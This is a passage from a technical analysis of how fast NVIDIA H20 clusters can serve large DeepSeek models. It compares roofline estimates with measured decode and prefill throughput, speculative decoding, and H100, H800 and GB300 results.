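Longer contexts reduce both limits in proportion. At 128K tokens per request, the tensor-parallel cluster has room for 4 requests and the expert-parallel cluster for 40. With sparse attention, which DeepSeek-V3.2 uses, the model reads only the most relevant part of the cache at each step, which cuts the tensor-parallel layout's cache reading from 9.2 to 2.3 ms. This does not make room for more requests, because the rest of the cache has to stay in memory in case it is needed for a later token.

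The H20's larger memory helps here. Sixteen 80 GB H100s with the same overhead would have room for about 42 requests in the tensor-parallel layout and 200 in the expert-parallel one. They would also take longer than the H20s to read the weights. An operator with H100s would probably spread the model over more chips, which leaves more memory for requests on each.

### Where arithmetic catches up

Liu concludes that the H20 cannot reach its arithmetic limit because the cluster runs out of memory first. This is correct for the tensor-parallel layout, which could not reach the limit even with unlimited memory capacity. Each additional request adds 0.14 ms of memory reading and 0.05 ms of arithmetic, so the gap between the two grows with the batch.

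The conclusion does not carry over to the expert-parallel layout. There, reading the weights takes 14.7 ms however many requests there are, and each request adds only 0.009 ms of cache reading (0.58 ms divided by 64). Each request also adds 0.0467 ms of arithmetic (2.99 ms divided by 64). The two accounts are equal when

14.7 + 0.009 × B = 0.0467 × B

which gives a batch of about 390 requests, well below the capacity limit of 644. With the cluster full, arithmetic would take 30 ms per step and memory 20.5 ms.

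The network takes 10.7 ms per token at 64 requests, of which 7.0 ms is fixed delay and the rest grows with the batch. Network time passes memory time at about 160 requests and reaches 44 ms at 644, where it is longer than either memory or computation time. On these figures, a full cluster could give each user at most 23 tokens per second, and a faster network would help before faster chips did.

Liu may underestimate the arithmetic time, because the 3.0 ms figure uses the H20's 8-bit speed for everything, including attention, while a cache of 70 KB per token implies 16-bit values. According to *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun (2025), DeepSeek's own release of an earlier model in the same family calculates attention in 16 bits. The H20 is half as fast at that precision. Arithmetic then takes longer than memory above about 215 requests and longer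 than the network above about 350, and it takes around 50 ms with a full cluster.

Sparse attention has the opposite effect. It cuts the arithmetic time for 64 requests to 1.5 ms, which raises the crossover, where arithmetic takes as long as memory access, to about 695 requests, more than the cluster can hold. If the chip does the remaining attention in 16 bits, the crossover falls to about 510 requests.

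This is because DeepSeek's attention uses a compressed record, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention during decode as far inside the memory-limited range on nearly all current accelerators, which is true of the more common designs. For DeepSeek's design, Meng and Pan (2026) calculate in *GQLA* that attention performs about 242 operations per byte when one chip handles all 128 heads. That is just under the H100's 16-bit ridge point of 295 and far above the H20's. An expert-parallel H20 is therefore limited by arithmetic in attention from the first request, and only the time it spends reading weights hides this. A tensor-parallel H20 reads the same record for only 8 heads, or about 15 operations per byte, so memory remains the limit.

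Whether an H20 suits a model thus depends partly on the model's design. StepFun calculated the ideal cost of attention with 8K of context, at rental prices of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800. For DeepSeek-V3, attention cost $0.128 per million tokens on the H20 and $0.054 on the H800. The H20 was cheaper for Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model with a more conventional design that needs 32 operations per byte, at $0.054 compared with $0.135 on the H800.

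Estimates for closed models are similarly uncertain because their attention designs are mostly unpublished. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA's research group, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) put the intensity of DeepSeek-V3 at about 90 operations per byte with 32 users, and that of Llama 3 405B, a dense model from Meta, at about 42. Both are far below the ridge point of roughly 560 for the Blackwell-like chip they modeled. On an H20, which has a ridge point of 74, arithmetic would limit DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3 405B.

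### One request at a time

Some work depends on how fast a model can generate a single sequence of text. With only one request, each layer can start only after the previous one finishes, so almost nothing can overlap. Liu therefore adds the separate time estimates together instead of taking the longest.

In the tensor-parallel layout, one request uses only 8 experts per layer, so each chip reads about 2.4 GB, which takes 0.6 ms. The 122 exchanges still take 33 microseconds each, or 4.0 ms in total. A few smaller items bring the step to 4.9 ms, so the upper bound on writing speed is about 205 tokens per second.

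The expert-parallel layout is slower. The chip responsible for the request must read its full copy of the shared weights, which takes nearly 5 ms, while most of the other chips have little to do. The 116 exchanges, with a measured delay of 60 microseconds each, add another 7.0 ms. The step takes 11.8 ms in total, which gives about 85 tokens per second.

So the layout with room for nine times as many requests is 2.4 times slower for one request. Delays between chips account for most of the time in both cases. Faster chips or more of them would hardly help, since each chip's share of the reading is already small.

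The 33-microsecond delay can be reduced, however. Liu found nearly the same delay within a node as between nodes, which suggests that it comes from the software that starts each exchange rather than from the wires. Better-optimized production systems reach about 10 microseconds, which would raise the tensor-parallel bound to roughly 480 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues calculate that delays must fall to around 1 microsecond before a large group of chips can make full use of its memory bandwidth.

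All of this also applies to chips with stronger arithmetic. For a single request, arithmetic takes about 0.05 ms of the tensor-parallel step on H20s. An export limit on arithmetic speed therefore barely slows a user who wants one fast stream of text and can dedicate 16 chips to it.

### How far real chips fall short

All of Liu's step times are calculated floors, the least time a step could take under the stated assumptions. By July 2026, Liu had measured the cluster's components but had not yet compared the floors with measured steps of the running model. In component tests, the H20s delivered 81% of their rated memory bandwidth and 89% of their rated 8-bit speed. Using measured rates throughout raises the floors by 15–24%.

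The shortfall can be much larger for single requests. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA chips, one request at a time, with 16-bit weights. The table gives the results for one of these models, Qwen-2.5-7B, with 2,048 tokens of context. The floor is the time needed to read the weights and the cache at the rated bandwidth.

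| Chip | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Floor (ms) | Measured (ms) | Share of possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 81% |
| L40S | 864 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 72% |
| A100 80GB | 2,039 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 27% |

The L4, a small and cheap chip, takes close to the minimum time its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 takes almost four times its minimum. Older chips therefore lag by less than their data sheets suggest. The H100 has 64% more bandwidth than the A100 but was only 43% faster.

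Chen attributes the gap to the time the host computer spends launching each small piece of work, which is about the same on every chip and so takes up a larger share of the step on a fast one. A test partly supports this. CUDA Graphs, a technique that records the whole sequence of launches once and replays it, made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. But the H100 still took 11.8 ms, about two and a half times its floor, so launch time of this kind explains only some of the shortfall.

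Chen tested small models, each on a single chip, using general-purpose software instead of a tuned serving system, and did not test an H20. So 27% of Liu's 205 tokens per second is not a sound forecast, particularly since Liu's bound already includes the delay in starting each exchange. The measurements do show that a single-request floor is a poor prediction of actual speed. The problem shrinks as requests are added. Going from one request to four on the H100 lengthened the step by only 25%, since more of the time went into useful work.

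Larger batches do not remove the error. In *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference*, Pandey, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared roofline estimates with measured decode steps for models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The estimates were off by an average of 40% on the H100 and 56% on the GB300, a newer system. If an estimate is 40% too low, the real step takes about 1.7 times as long as estimated. The researchers attribute the error to the fixed overhead of small operations, which counts of bytes and operations leave out. A more detailed model that included this overhead cut the average errors to 9% and 17%.

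Quantization gains also depend on software. On the L4, storing the weights in 4 bits should have made decode almost four times as fast. Chen found that decode sped up by a factor of 3.6 with one software package, 1.4 with another, and hardly at all with a third. An analyst who halves the bytes in a calculation is assuming that someone has written good code for that chip and number format.

Liu's estimate of 9.2 ms for reading the cache in the tensor-parallel layout relies on the same assumption. Meng and Pan timed attention code on a 141 GB H20 with the heads split as they would be across eight chips. The workload needed about 30 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth should have limited the speed and the H20 should have beaten the H800. Instead, with a widely used attention program, the H20 was less than a third as fast. At the measured rate, attention for 64 requests would take about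 41 ms per step, more than Liu's no-overlap total for all the work in a step. The program probably processes heads in large fixed blocks, which wastes arithmetic when a chip has only a few heads, and the H20 has much less arithmetic capacity to spare than the H800.

Meng and Pan then converted the model to a form of attention whose cache can be split among chips, and used a program suited to it. The conversion barely changed the model's average score on eight benchmarks, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With the new form of attention, the H20 ran the model a third faster than the H800 did, close to its 43% advantage in bandwidth.

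## Writing speed measured on H20 clusters

Engineers at Ant Group have published two studies of H20 clusters serving large models under load. Because the company runs so many H20s that a small gain in output saves a lot of money, its engineers have tuned their software more carefully than most operators would. Their results are closer to the best the chip can do than to what a new operator would get.

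Both studies rely on **speculative decoding**. A small module drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Each pass through the weights can therefore produce more than one token. But checking takes extra arithmetic, and the H20 has little spare computing capacity once batches grow.

### DeepSeek-R1 on 16 chips

For the first study, published in September 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on two nodes of 96 GB H20s in the expert-parallel layout. Prompts were 4,096 tokens long and answers 1,536. The engineers raised the number of requests step by step and took the median of 100 throughput readings at each level. Ant Group's three service tiers use different batch sizes:

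| Tier | Limit per token (ms) | Requests per chip | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| Pro | 50 | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| Max | 30 | 12 | 423 | 35 |

The last column is each chip's output divided by its number of requests. These speeds are equivalent to 67, 47 and 28 ms per token, just inside the three limits.

Users on the Max tier receive text more than twice as fast as those on Base, but each chip produces 41% less. The Base tier handles 50% more requests than Pro but gets only 6% more output from each chip, which suggests that about 700 tokens per second per chip is close to the maximum for this model and software.

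These figures cover only the decode chips, which generate the answers. Ant Group also runs two prefill nodes for each pair of decode nodes. Base-tier output averages about 357 tokens per second per chip across all 32 chips.

The results also offer a check on the roofline method. On the Base tier, the model checked two tokens per request in each pass and kept 1.8 to 1.9 on average, so a pass took about 124 ms. The same calculation gives about 88 ms for Pro and 72 ms for Max, where the model checked three tokens and kept about 2.5. Liu's rates for a similar cluster, adjusted for the shorter context and the extra tokens, give these ranges:

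| Tier | Perfect overlap (ms) | No overlap (ms) | Measured (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96 | 167 | 124 |
| Pro | 66 | 118 | 88 |
| Max | 40 | 76 | 72 |

All three measured times fall within their ranges, though these are wide. At Liu's rates, network communication takes longer than memory access or arithmetic in every tier. Zhang and colleagues observed that computation and communication both begin to saturate at large batch sizes.

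### DeepSeek-V4-Pro with one request

The second study, which LMSYS published in August 2026, covers the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 141 GB H20s. When handling a single request, one node of eight chips wrote up to 271 tokens per second. The best comparable result for the B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, which is 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has a larger lead than that in both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

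The ratio of 1.42 is approximate because the B300 figure comes from a separate test. The H20 generated 213 tokens per second with 4K tokens of input, 269 with 32K, 271 with 256K and 183 with a million. A longer prompt should not make decoding faster. The most likely explanation is that some of the generated text was easier to predict, so the model accepted more of the drafted tokens. A benchmark program supplied the prompts, so speeds in real conversations could differ.

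The gap is this small because delays take up most of the time with a single request, as in Liu's estimates. Without speculative decoding, a two-node H20 setup wrote only 38 tokens per second, or one every 26 ms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*. Even at one byte per weight, the eight chips of a node could read them all in 1.3 ms, about 5% of the 26 ms.

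Newer chips show the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a collection built around the firm's public benchmark, examines GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, eight B200s, from the generation after the H100, could write about 3,000 tokens per second for one user. Real systems are far slower, mainly because of launch delays like those in Chen's tests.

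Better software could reopen the gap. TileRT, for example, compiles the whole decode step into a single program that keeps running on the chip. On eight B200s it reached 340 tokens per second with an 8K prompt, three times the best result for conventional software on B300s at the same 8-bit precision. But each node running TileRT can serve only one request at a time.

H20s might gain from the same approach, but the published TileRT results are all from B200s. The 141 GB H20 has the same memory bandwidth as the H200, and SemiAnalysis' figures imply a limit of about 900 tokens per second for eight H200s running GLM-5 at 8 bits.

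### DeepSeek-V4-Pro with many requests

For higher throughput, LMSYS reports results from 16 H20s in the expert-parallel layout. With 8K prompts, they were:

| Requests per chip | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 77 |
| 2 | 131 | 65 |
| 4 | 238 | 59 |
| 8 | 399 | 50 |
| 16 | 582 | 36 |
| 32 | 762 | 24 |

Performance with 4K prompts was almost the same. At 16 requests per chip, a node wrote 4,670 tokens per second, and each user waited 27.4 ms per token, which would meet the 30 ms limit of Ant Group's best tier.

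At 32 requests per chip, the H20s generated 760 tokens per second per chip with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, slightly more than the 675 they had generated with R1 a year earlier, even though V4-Pro is 2.4 times the size. Part of the improvement comes from the 141 GB card, which has 20% more memory bandwidth, and part from the model's design. Wccftech reports that at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor and a KV cache 10% of the size. The rest of the improvement comes from software.

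The results in the table are less favorable at normal commercial speeds, which IFP's experts put at 70 tokens per second or more. In this layout, the H20s reach that speed only when each chip handles one request, which cuts its output to a tenth of the maximum. An operator who can accept 24 tokens per second per user needs about one-tenth as many chips as one who needs 70, for the same total output.

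A second layout is faster for a handful of users. Each of two nodes holds half the model's layers, and the eight chips in a node share the work on every layer. With eight requests in total, each user gets about 95 tokens per second. At 16 requests this layout is slower than the expert-parallel one, giving each user 66 tokens per second compared with 77.

**Long contexts.** At a context of a million tokens, 32 H20s had room for four requests per chip, or 128 in all. Each chip wrote 177 tokens per second, or about 44 per user. With 16 chips, there was room for only two requests per chip, because each chip had to hold a larger share of the experts. The H20's slow arithmetic therefore does not rule out very long contexts, at least for decode.

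### How software more than doubled the output

The study also compares successive versions of the software on the same chips. The figures below are for 32 H20s with 4K prompts and 32 requests per chip.

| Software version | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, DeepSeek's multi-token prediction | 320 | 10 |
| The same, optimized | 515 | 16 |
| 8-bit weights, DSpark | 592 | 18 |
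| 4-bit experts, smaller cache, DSpark | 703 | 22 |

The total gain is a factor of 2.2. An operator using the first version would need more than twice as many chips for the same output, and each user would wait twice as long for a token. Any estimate of an H20 fleet's output therefore depends heavily on the date and quality of its software.

Multi-token prediction is DeepSeek's built-in way of drafting tokens for speculative decoding. DSpark, a newer method from researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University, drafts a whole block at once. Switching from multi-token prediction to DSpark raised output by 44% with one request per chip, but by only 15% with 32 requests per chip.

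The gain shrinks as batches grow because a batch of B requests with K drafted tokens each gives the large model B × K tokens to check, as LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) explains. Beyond some batch size, checking takes more time than it saves. DSpark limits this work by estimating how likely the model is to accept each drafted token and leaving out the unlikely ones.

Zhang and colleagues had already encountered this problem with R1. At one request per chip, checking four tokens per pass instead of two raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. At 32 requests per chip, the same change cut output from 675 to 554 tokens per second, because the model kept only about three of the four tokens and the H20 had no spare compute for the rejected ones. This is why Ant Group checks two tokens per pass on its cheaper tiers and three on its fastest.

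**4-bit experts.** DeepSeek supplies the expert weights in 4 bits, a format LMSYS supported from the day the model was released (LMSYS, 2026). The H20 cannot calculate in 4 bits, so Ant Group's software stores the experts in that format and does the arithmetic in 8 bits. This change and a smaller cache, combined in the last row of the table, raised output by 42% at one request per chip, where reading weights matters most, and by 19% at 32 requests per chip.

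The 4-bit version only worked well after further tuning. The first version of the code used a separate step to round intermediate results to 8 bits. Merging that step into the one before it raised output by 44% at 32 requests per chip. If the same ratio applies to the final system, the 4-bit version would have produced about 490 tokens per second without the merge, fewer than the 8-bit version's 592.

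The limited evidence on accuracy is reassuring. The complete system correctly answered 95.5% of 1,000 grade-school math problems, just above the engineers' threshold of 95%. However, the engineers did not publish a comparable result for the 8-bit version of the same model, and such an easy test might not reveal small losses on harder work.

The software running DeepSeek-V4-Pro has to keep some working data to compress older parts of the context. Ant Group replaced the separate data for each entry with a compact running summary, which made room for 2.27 times as many cached tokens. The engineers saw no slowdown from this change. Combined with the space saved by 4-bit experts, it let the system cache 3.9 times as many tokens as the original on 32 chips, and ten times as many in the layout for a handful of users.

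The effect on output is largest with long contexts. With a context of a million tokens, the first version of the software had room for one request per chip and wrote 27 tokens per second. The final version writes 67 tokens per second with one request and 177 with four. Faster execution increases output about 2.5-fold, and room for more requests brings the total gain to 6.6-fold.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts get far more tokens than others, and the chips holding these busy experts delay the other chips. Ant Group records which experts real requests use, then spreads the busy ones across chips and makes copies of them. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output by 13.5%.

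Writing speed also depends on which node each expert is on, because links within a node are much faster than the network between nodes. In the R1 study, placing experts that often work together on the same node added about 5%. The size of the group matters for the same reason. About half the expert traffic stayed within a node on 16 chips, compared with a quarter on 32. With 32 requests per chip, the smaller group wrote 675 tokens per second per chip and the larger one 585. With eight requests per chip, the larger group was slightly faster, at 293 to 278, because each chip had fewer experts to read.

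Some of the other improvements compensate for the H20's slow arithmetic. Computing attention in 8 bits instead of 16 raised R1's output by 16.9% at 56 requests per chip. The chip's matrix instructions work in blocks of 64 rows, so small batches leave part of each block empty. Rearranging the calculation to use smaller blocks raised output by about 8% at two to four requests per chip.

### Is the H20 faster than the H100?

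In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) made the widely repeated claim that one of NVIDIA's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The article's headline names the H20. NVIDIA had samples at the time but had not begun mass production.

The figure is close to the 96 GB H20's 19% lead in memory bandwidth, so the claim is about right for a step limited only by memory bandwidth. In Meng and Pan's attention test, a 141 GB H20 beat an H800 by a third, which shows that such a lead can appear on real hardware when the model and code suit the chip.

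Large services give the opposite result. The systems below ran DeepSeek-V3 or R1, which have the same size and architecture.

| System | Decode chips | Context | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, Base tier | 16 | 4K input | 714 | 15 |
| H20, Pro tier | 16 | 4K input | 675 | 21 |
| H800, DeepSeek's own service | – | about 5K on average | 1,850 | 20–22 |
| H100, no speculative decoding | 72 | 2K input | 2,785 | – |
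| H100, simulated speculative decoding | 72 | 4K input | 2,172 | – |

DeepSeek reported the H800 figure in early 2025 as an average for its public service. The H800 is essentially an H100 with slower links between chips. The closest H20 comparison is Ant Group's Pro tier, because the two services have similar contexts and each give users about 21 tokens per second. In that comparison, an H800 generates 2.7 times as much text as an H20.

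LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a cluster of 96 H100s and reports a decode test on 72 of them. Each H100 node generated 22,300 tokens per second, 3.9 times the 5,700 from an H20 node. That ratio overstates the difference because the H100 test used prompts half as long. The test also loaded the decode chips as heavily as possible, while Ant Group had to keep the time per token under 70 ms.

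With 4K prompts and simulated speculative decoding, the H100 node generated 17,400 tokens per second, three times the H20 figure. This result is partly an estimate, because the engineers slowed the attention step to imitate the extra time needed to check drafts and assumed the model would accept 70% of them.

Part of the gap comes from factors other than the chips. The H100 test spread the experts over 72 chips, which left each chip more memory for requests. Zhang and colleagues list half as much network bandwidth between nodes for their H20s as for H800s. The H20 software, however, was several months newer. For large batches, a gap of about 2.5 to 3 times is a reasonable estimate, well below the 6.7-fold difference in peak arithmetic speed.

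The H100 therefore overtakes the H20 as batches grow. Liu's figures suggest that 16 H100s would catch up with 16 H20s at about 490 requests, or 30 per chip, when each group runs the 671-billion-parameter model with 8K contexts. This estimate ignores network time and assumes the H100s have enough memory for the requests. With few requests, both groups spend most of their time reading weights, which the H20s do faster. With more requests, arithmetic takes longer, and the H20s are slower at it. If the model checks two tokens per request in each pass, the crossover falls to about 13 requests per chip.

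Ant Group's Base and Pro tiers, with 48 and 32 requests per chip, are well past that point. The Max tier, with 12 requests per chip but three tokens per pass, is probably past it too. So the 2023 claim is plausible for small batches but wrong for the cheap, high-volume service that Ant Group and DeepSeek run.

### Comparison with GB300 racks

The strongest published results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips with fast links between all of them. PyTorch reports about 11,200 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second. The test, run in June 2026 on SemiAnalysis' benchmark, used 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. At the same speed per user and prompt length, an H20 writes 399 tokens per second, which would make the GB300 28 times as fast per chip.

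But the benchmark counts input tokens as well as output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* uses the same throughput measure to calculate a cost per million "total tokens", and its results confirm that input is included. In one test, 72 chips served 18 requests at once, and each user received 73 tokens per second. The whole rack therefore produced at most about 1,320 output tokens per second, but the reported throughput adds up to nearly 10,000, so the rest must be input tokens.

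With 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, one token in nine is output. The 11,200 figure therefore works out to about 1,240 output tokens per second per chip, 3.1 times the H20's 399.

That ratio is too favorable to the H20, because the GB300 figure averages over all the chips, including those that only read prompts, while the H20 figure covers only decode chips. One configuration that PyTorch lists for the benchmark uses 40 chips for prefill and 32 for decode. If that configuration produced the 11,200 result, each GB300 decode chip wrote about 2,800 tokens per second, seven times as many as an H20. Each of those chips would then handle about 56 requests at once, at a speed an H20 can sustain for only eight.

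The gap is wider for a complete service because the H20 is even further behind at prefill. At the prefill rates LMSYS measured on H20s, each decode chip would need three to six more chips to process its prompts. Averaged over all of these chips, output would be about 60 to 100 tokens per second per chip, so the GB300 would be 12 to 21 times as fast. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* separately reports that the B300 series outperforms Hopper chips in general by a factor of 10 to 20 on work that mixes reading and writing.

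| What the comparison counts | GB300 lead over H20 at about 50 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|
| Input and output on GB300, output only on H20 | 28× (not a valid comparison) |
| Output, all GB300 chips against H20 decode chips | 3.1× |
| Output, decode chips only | about 7× |
| Output, all chips on both sides | about 12–21× |

The lead also depends on the measurement date. GB300 output at 50 tokens per second per user rose fivefold between April and June 2026 on the same hardware, partly because the later runs used speculative decoding.

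The H100 also trails Blackwell racks by a wide margin. SemiAnalysis found a difference of up to 55 times between the H100 and the GB200 NVL72, the rack before the GB300, at 75 tokens per second per user. Much of that advantage comes from the links, since traffic between experts moves about 18 times as fast inside an NVL72 rack as over an ordinary data-center network. An eight-chip node of H20s or H100s has to use that slower network whenever the model spreads beyond the node.

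## Reading prompts and other work that needs arithmetic

The H20's lower arithmetic speed slows a model most when it reads its prompt. Liu calculates the time for an 8,192-token prompt, using the same 671-billion-parameter model and 16 H20s as in the decode estimates. Each token uses 37 billion weights, with two operations per weight, so the prompt needs 606 trillion operations. The H20s need 256 ms at half their 8-bit peak, plus up to about 25 ms for attention. Sixteen H100s at the same efficiency would need about 38 ms.

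A quarter of a second is a short wait for one user, but each prompt occupies all 16 chips, so the larger effect is on capacity. On these figures, the H20s can read about 4 such prompts per second and the H100s about 26.

### Measured reading speeds

The measured gap is smaller than the estimated one. With DeepSeek-R1 and 4,096-token prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured 16,500 input tokens per second on a node of eight H20s. LMSYS measured 50,302 per H100 node with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture. The H100 node was three times as fast, although the H100 has 6.7 times the peak arithmetic speed.

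If we count only multiplications by the weights, the H20 node ran at about 52% of its peak and the H100 nodes at about 24%. Liu's assumption of 50% is therefore about right for the H20 but too high for the H100. At 24%, 16 H100s would need about 80 ms for the 8K prompt rather than 38 ms.

The tests also had different aims. Ant Group keeps each prefill job on a single node to deliver the first token within the promised time. The H100 engineers spread the work over four nodes to maximize throughput and reported waits of 2 to 5 seconds for the first token. DeepSeek's public service averaged 32,206 input tokens per second per node, excluding text it had already cached. That is only twice the H20 figure, but it is an average over real traffic rather than a full-load test.

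For the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LMSYS tested groups of two and four H20 nodes:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Time to first token, two nodes (s) | Time to first token, four nodes (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 16K | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 32K | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 128K | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 256K | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| 1M | 79.2 | 43.7 |

Each node holds a share of the model's layers, and the software splits the prompt into chunks that pass from node to node. A short prompt yields too few chunks to keep four nodes busy, so the extra nodes only add delay. For a million-token prompt, doubling the number of nodes cuts the wait by 45% and uses about 10% more total chip time.

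Ant Group promises the first token within 2 seconds on its cheapest tier for R1. That limit would allow a new 16K-token prompt but not a 32K one. An H20 cluster can process a whole book or a large code base, but the user has to wait.

### Uneven work between experts

The expert-parallel layout keeps traffic low because each chip receives only the tokens routed to its own experts. But LMSYS found that during prefill on H20s, waiting for the chips with the busiest experts took more time than the reduced traffic saved.

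The engineers instead gave each of a node's eight chips a slice of every expert, so all eight process the same tokens and have the same amount of work. The chips must exchange data for the full sequence in every layer, but this traffic stays inside the node, where the H20's full-speed links can carry it.

Uneven load also slows stronger chips. In the H100 test, simulating perfectly even use of the experts raised the speed from 50,302 to 59,337 input tokens per second per node.

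The H20 engineers also tuned their code to the expert loads they saw in production, which cut the time to first token for a 32K prompt by 11%.

### Speculative decoding at large batches

Decode can run short of arithmetic too, when the model checks many drafted tokens for a large batch.

The clearest case is the fall in R1's output from 675 to 554 tokens per second at 32 requests per chip. Zhang and colleagues list the same settings for both figures, one drafting step and two tokens to check, which can't be right. The 675 figure matches Ant Group's Pro tier, which checks two tokens, so the 554 figure must be the mislabeled one. It very probably used three drafting steps and four tokens to check, because the single-request comparison just before it tests those settings against checking two tokens.

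The timing supports this reading. The length of a pass is the number of requests, times the tokens kept per request, divided by output per second:

| Requests per chip | Tokens checked per request | Tokens kept (about) | Output (tokens/s per chip) | Time per pass (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.85 | 43 | 43 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.1 | 52 | 60 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.85 | 675 | 88 |
| 32 | 4 | 3.1 | 554 | 179 |

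Drafting more tokens ahead raises output only if the number of tokens kept grows faster than the time needed to check them. With 32 requests, checking twice as many tokens takes twice as long, as expected when arithmetic limits speed. The model keeps only 1.7 times as many, so output falls by 18%. With one request, checking twice as many tokens takes only 1.4 times as long and the model still keeps 1.7 times as many, so output rises by 21%.

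Both settings use speculation, so the 18% loss measures the effect of drafting too far ahead, not the effect of drafting itself.

The same decline appears on other hardware. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that larger batches steadily reduce the relative speedup, and more so for larger models. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) tested ten mixture-of-experts models and found that recent ones with many small experts gain more at small batch sizes. One reason is that the drafted tokens often share experts, which lessens the concern that each token might bring in new experts and so more weights to read.

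### Reusing what the model has already read

The easiest way to speed up prefill is to avoid repeating it. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a web browser or code interpreter, receives a slightly longer version of the same text at every step. If the operator keeps the KV cache from the previous step, the model has to process only the new part.

Reusing cached text can save a large amount of prefill. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from DeepSeek, recorded coding agents that took 157 steps on average. The mean context was 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new at each step, so 98.7% of the text was already in the cache. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that, without any reuse, the coding assistant Claude Code needs about 21 times as much prefill per output token as chatbots do.

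*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) concludes that effective caching makes decode the larger part of an agent's work, which would suit the H20 well. But this depends on how much of the text the cache covers, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) finds that this share varies widely between applications, reaching 99% at the highest.

Billing records in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) suggest that coding agents can still have a good deal of new text to read even when most of their tokens are cached. Cached text made up 94.75% of the agents' tokens, and output made up 0.36%. The remaining 4.9% was presumably almost all new input, or about 14 new tokens read for every token written.

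Storage is the other limit. In the same records, the cached text the model used at each step grew from about 70,000 tokens early in a session to 372,000 near the end. Wu and colleagues found that operators have to keep most of these caches on disks, and that fetching them can take longer than the arithmetic. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they estimated that the system fetches about 22 GB of cache per thousand trillion operations.

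The H20's weak arithmetic is an advantage here because slower processing requires less data per second from storage. A node of eight H20s running at half its peak speed would need to fetch about 26 GB per second, which is within the 50 GB per second of a fast storage connection. A node of H100s would need 87 GB per second even at a quarter of its peak speed.

### How many prefill chips an agent needs

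An example puts these pieces together. An agent sends DeepSeek-V4-Pro a context of 65,536 tokens and gets back 512, on H20s throughout. The number of prefill chips needed for each decode chip is

(new input tokens ÷ output tokens) × (decode speed per chip ÷ prefill speed per chip)

LMSYS measured 16 chips reading 16,130 tokens per second at this length, or about 1,008 per chip. It also measured a decode chip handling 16 requests, which wrote 516.5 tokens per second, or about 32 per user. The second ratio is therefore about one half.

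With nothing in the cache, each request needs 65 chip-seconds to read the prompt and 1 chip-second to write the response. The operator would need 66 prefill chips for every decode chip.

| Share of context in cache | New tokens | Prefill H20s per decode H20 | Output averaged over all chips (tokens/s per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 66 | 8 |
| 90% | 6,554 | 7–12 | 41–68 |
| 98.7% | 852 | 1–2 | 180–280 |

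The lower chip counts assume that the operator can combine short pieces of new text and process them as efficiently as one long prompt. The higher counts use the slower speeds that LMSYS measured for single prompts of 8K and 4K tokens. Both counts leave out the work of computing attention between the new text and the cached text, so the operator would need somewhat more chips in practice.

The middle row is close to a standard test that *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases on real agent traffic. The row's 13 new tokens per output token also nearly match the 14 in the billing records. At this level of reuse, an H20 fleet serving agents uses about nine-tenths of its chips for reading prompts. Multiplying the number of H20s by their decode speed would overstate such a fleet's output by a factor of 8 to 13.

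The cached share also varies widely between requests, even when it averages 90%. Wang and colleagues found that 70% to 80% of requests had more than 95% of their text in the cache, while a few had as little as 2%. Those few cause much of the prefill work, and their users wait longest.

The best division of chips between prefill and decode depends on the lengths of the prompts and answers. On eight H100s running small models, Pandey and colleagues got the most output with one prefill chip when prompts had 1,024 tokens and answers had 2,048, and with six when prompts had 32,768 tokens and answers had 256. They calculate that an operator who used a single ratio for all workloads would lose 41% to 43% of the possible output in the worst case.

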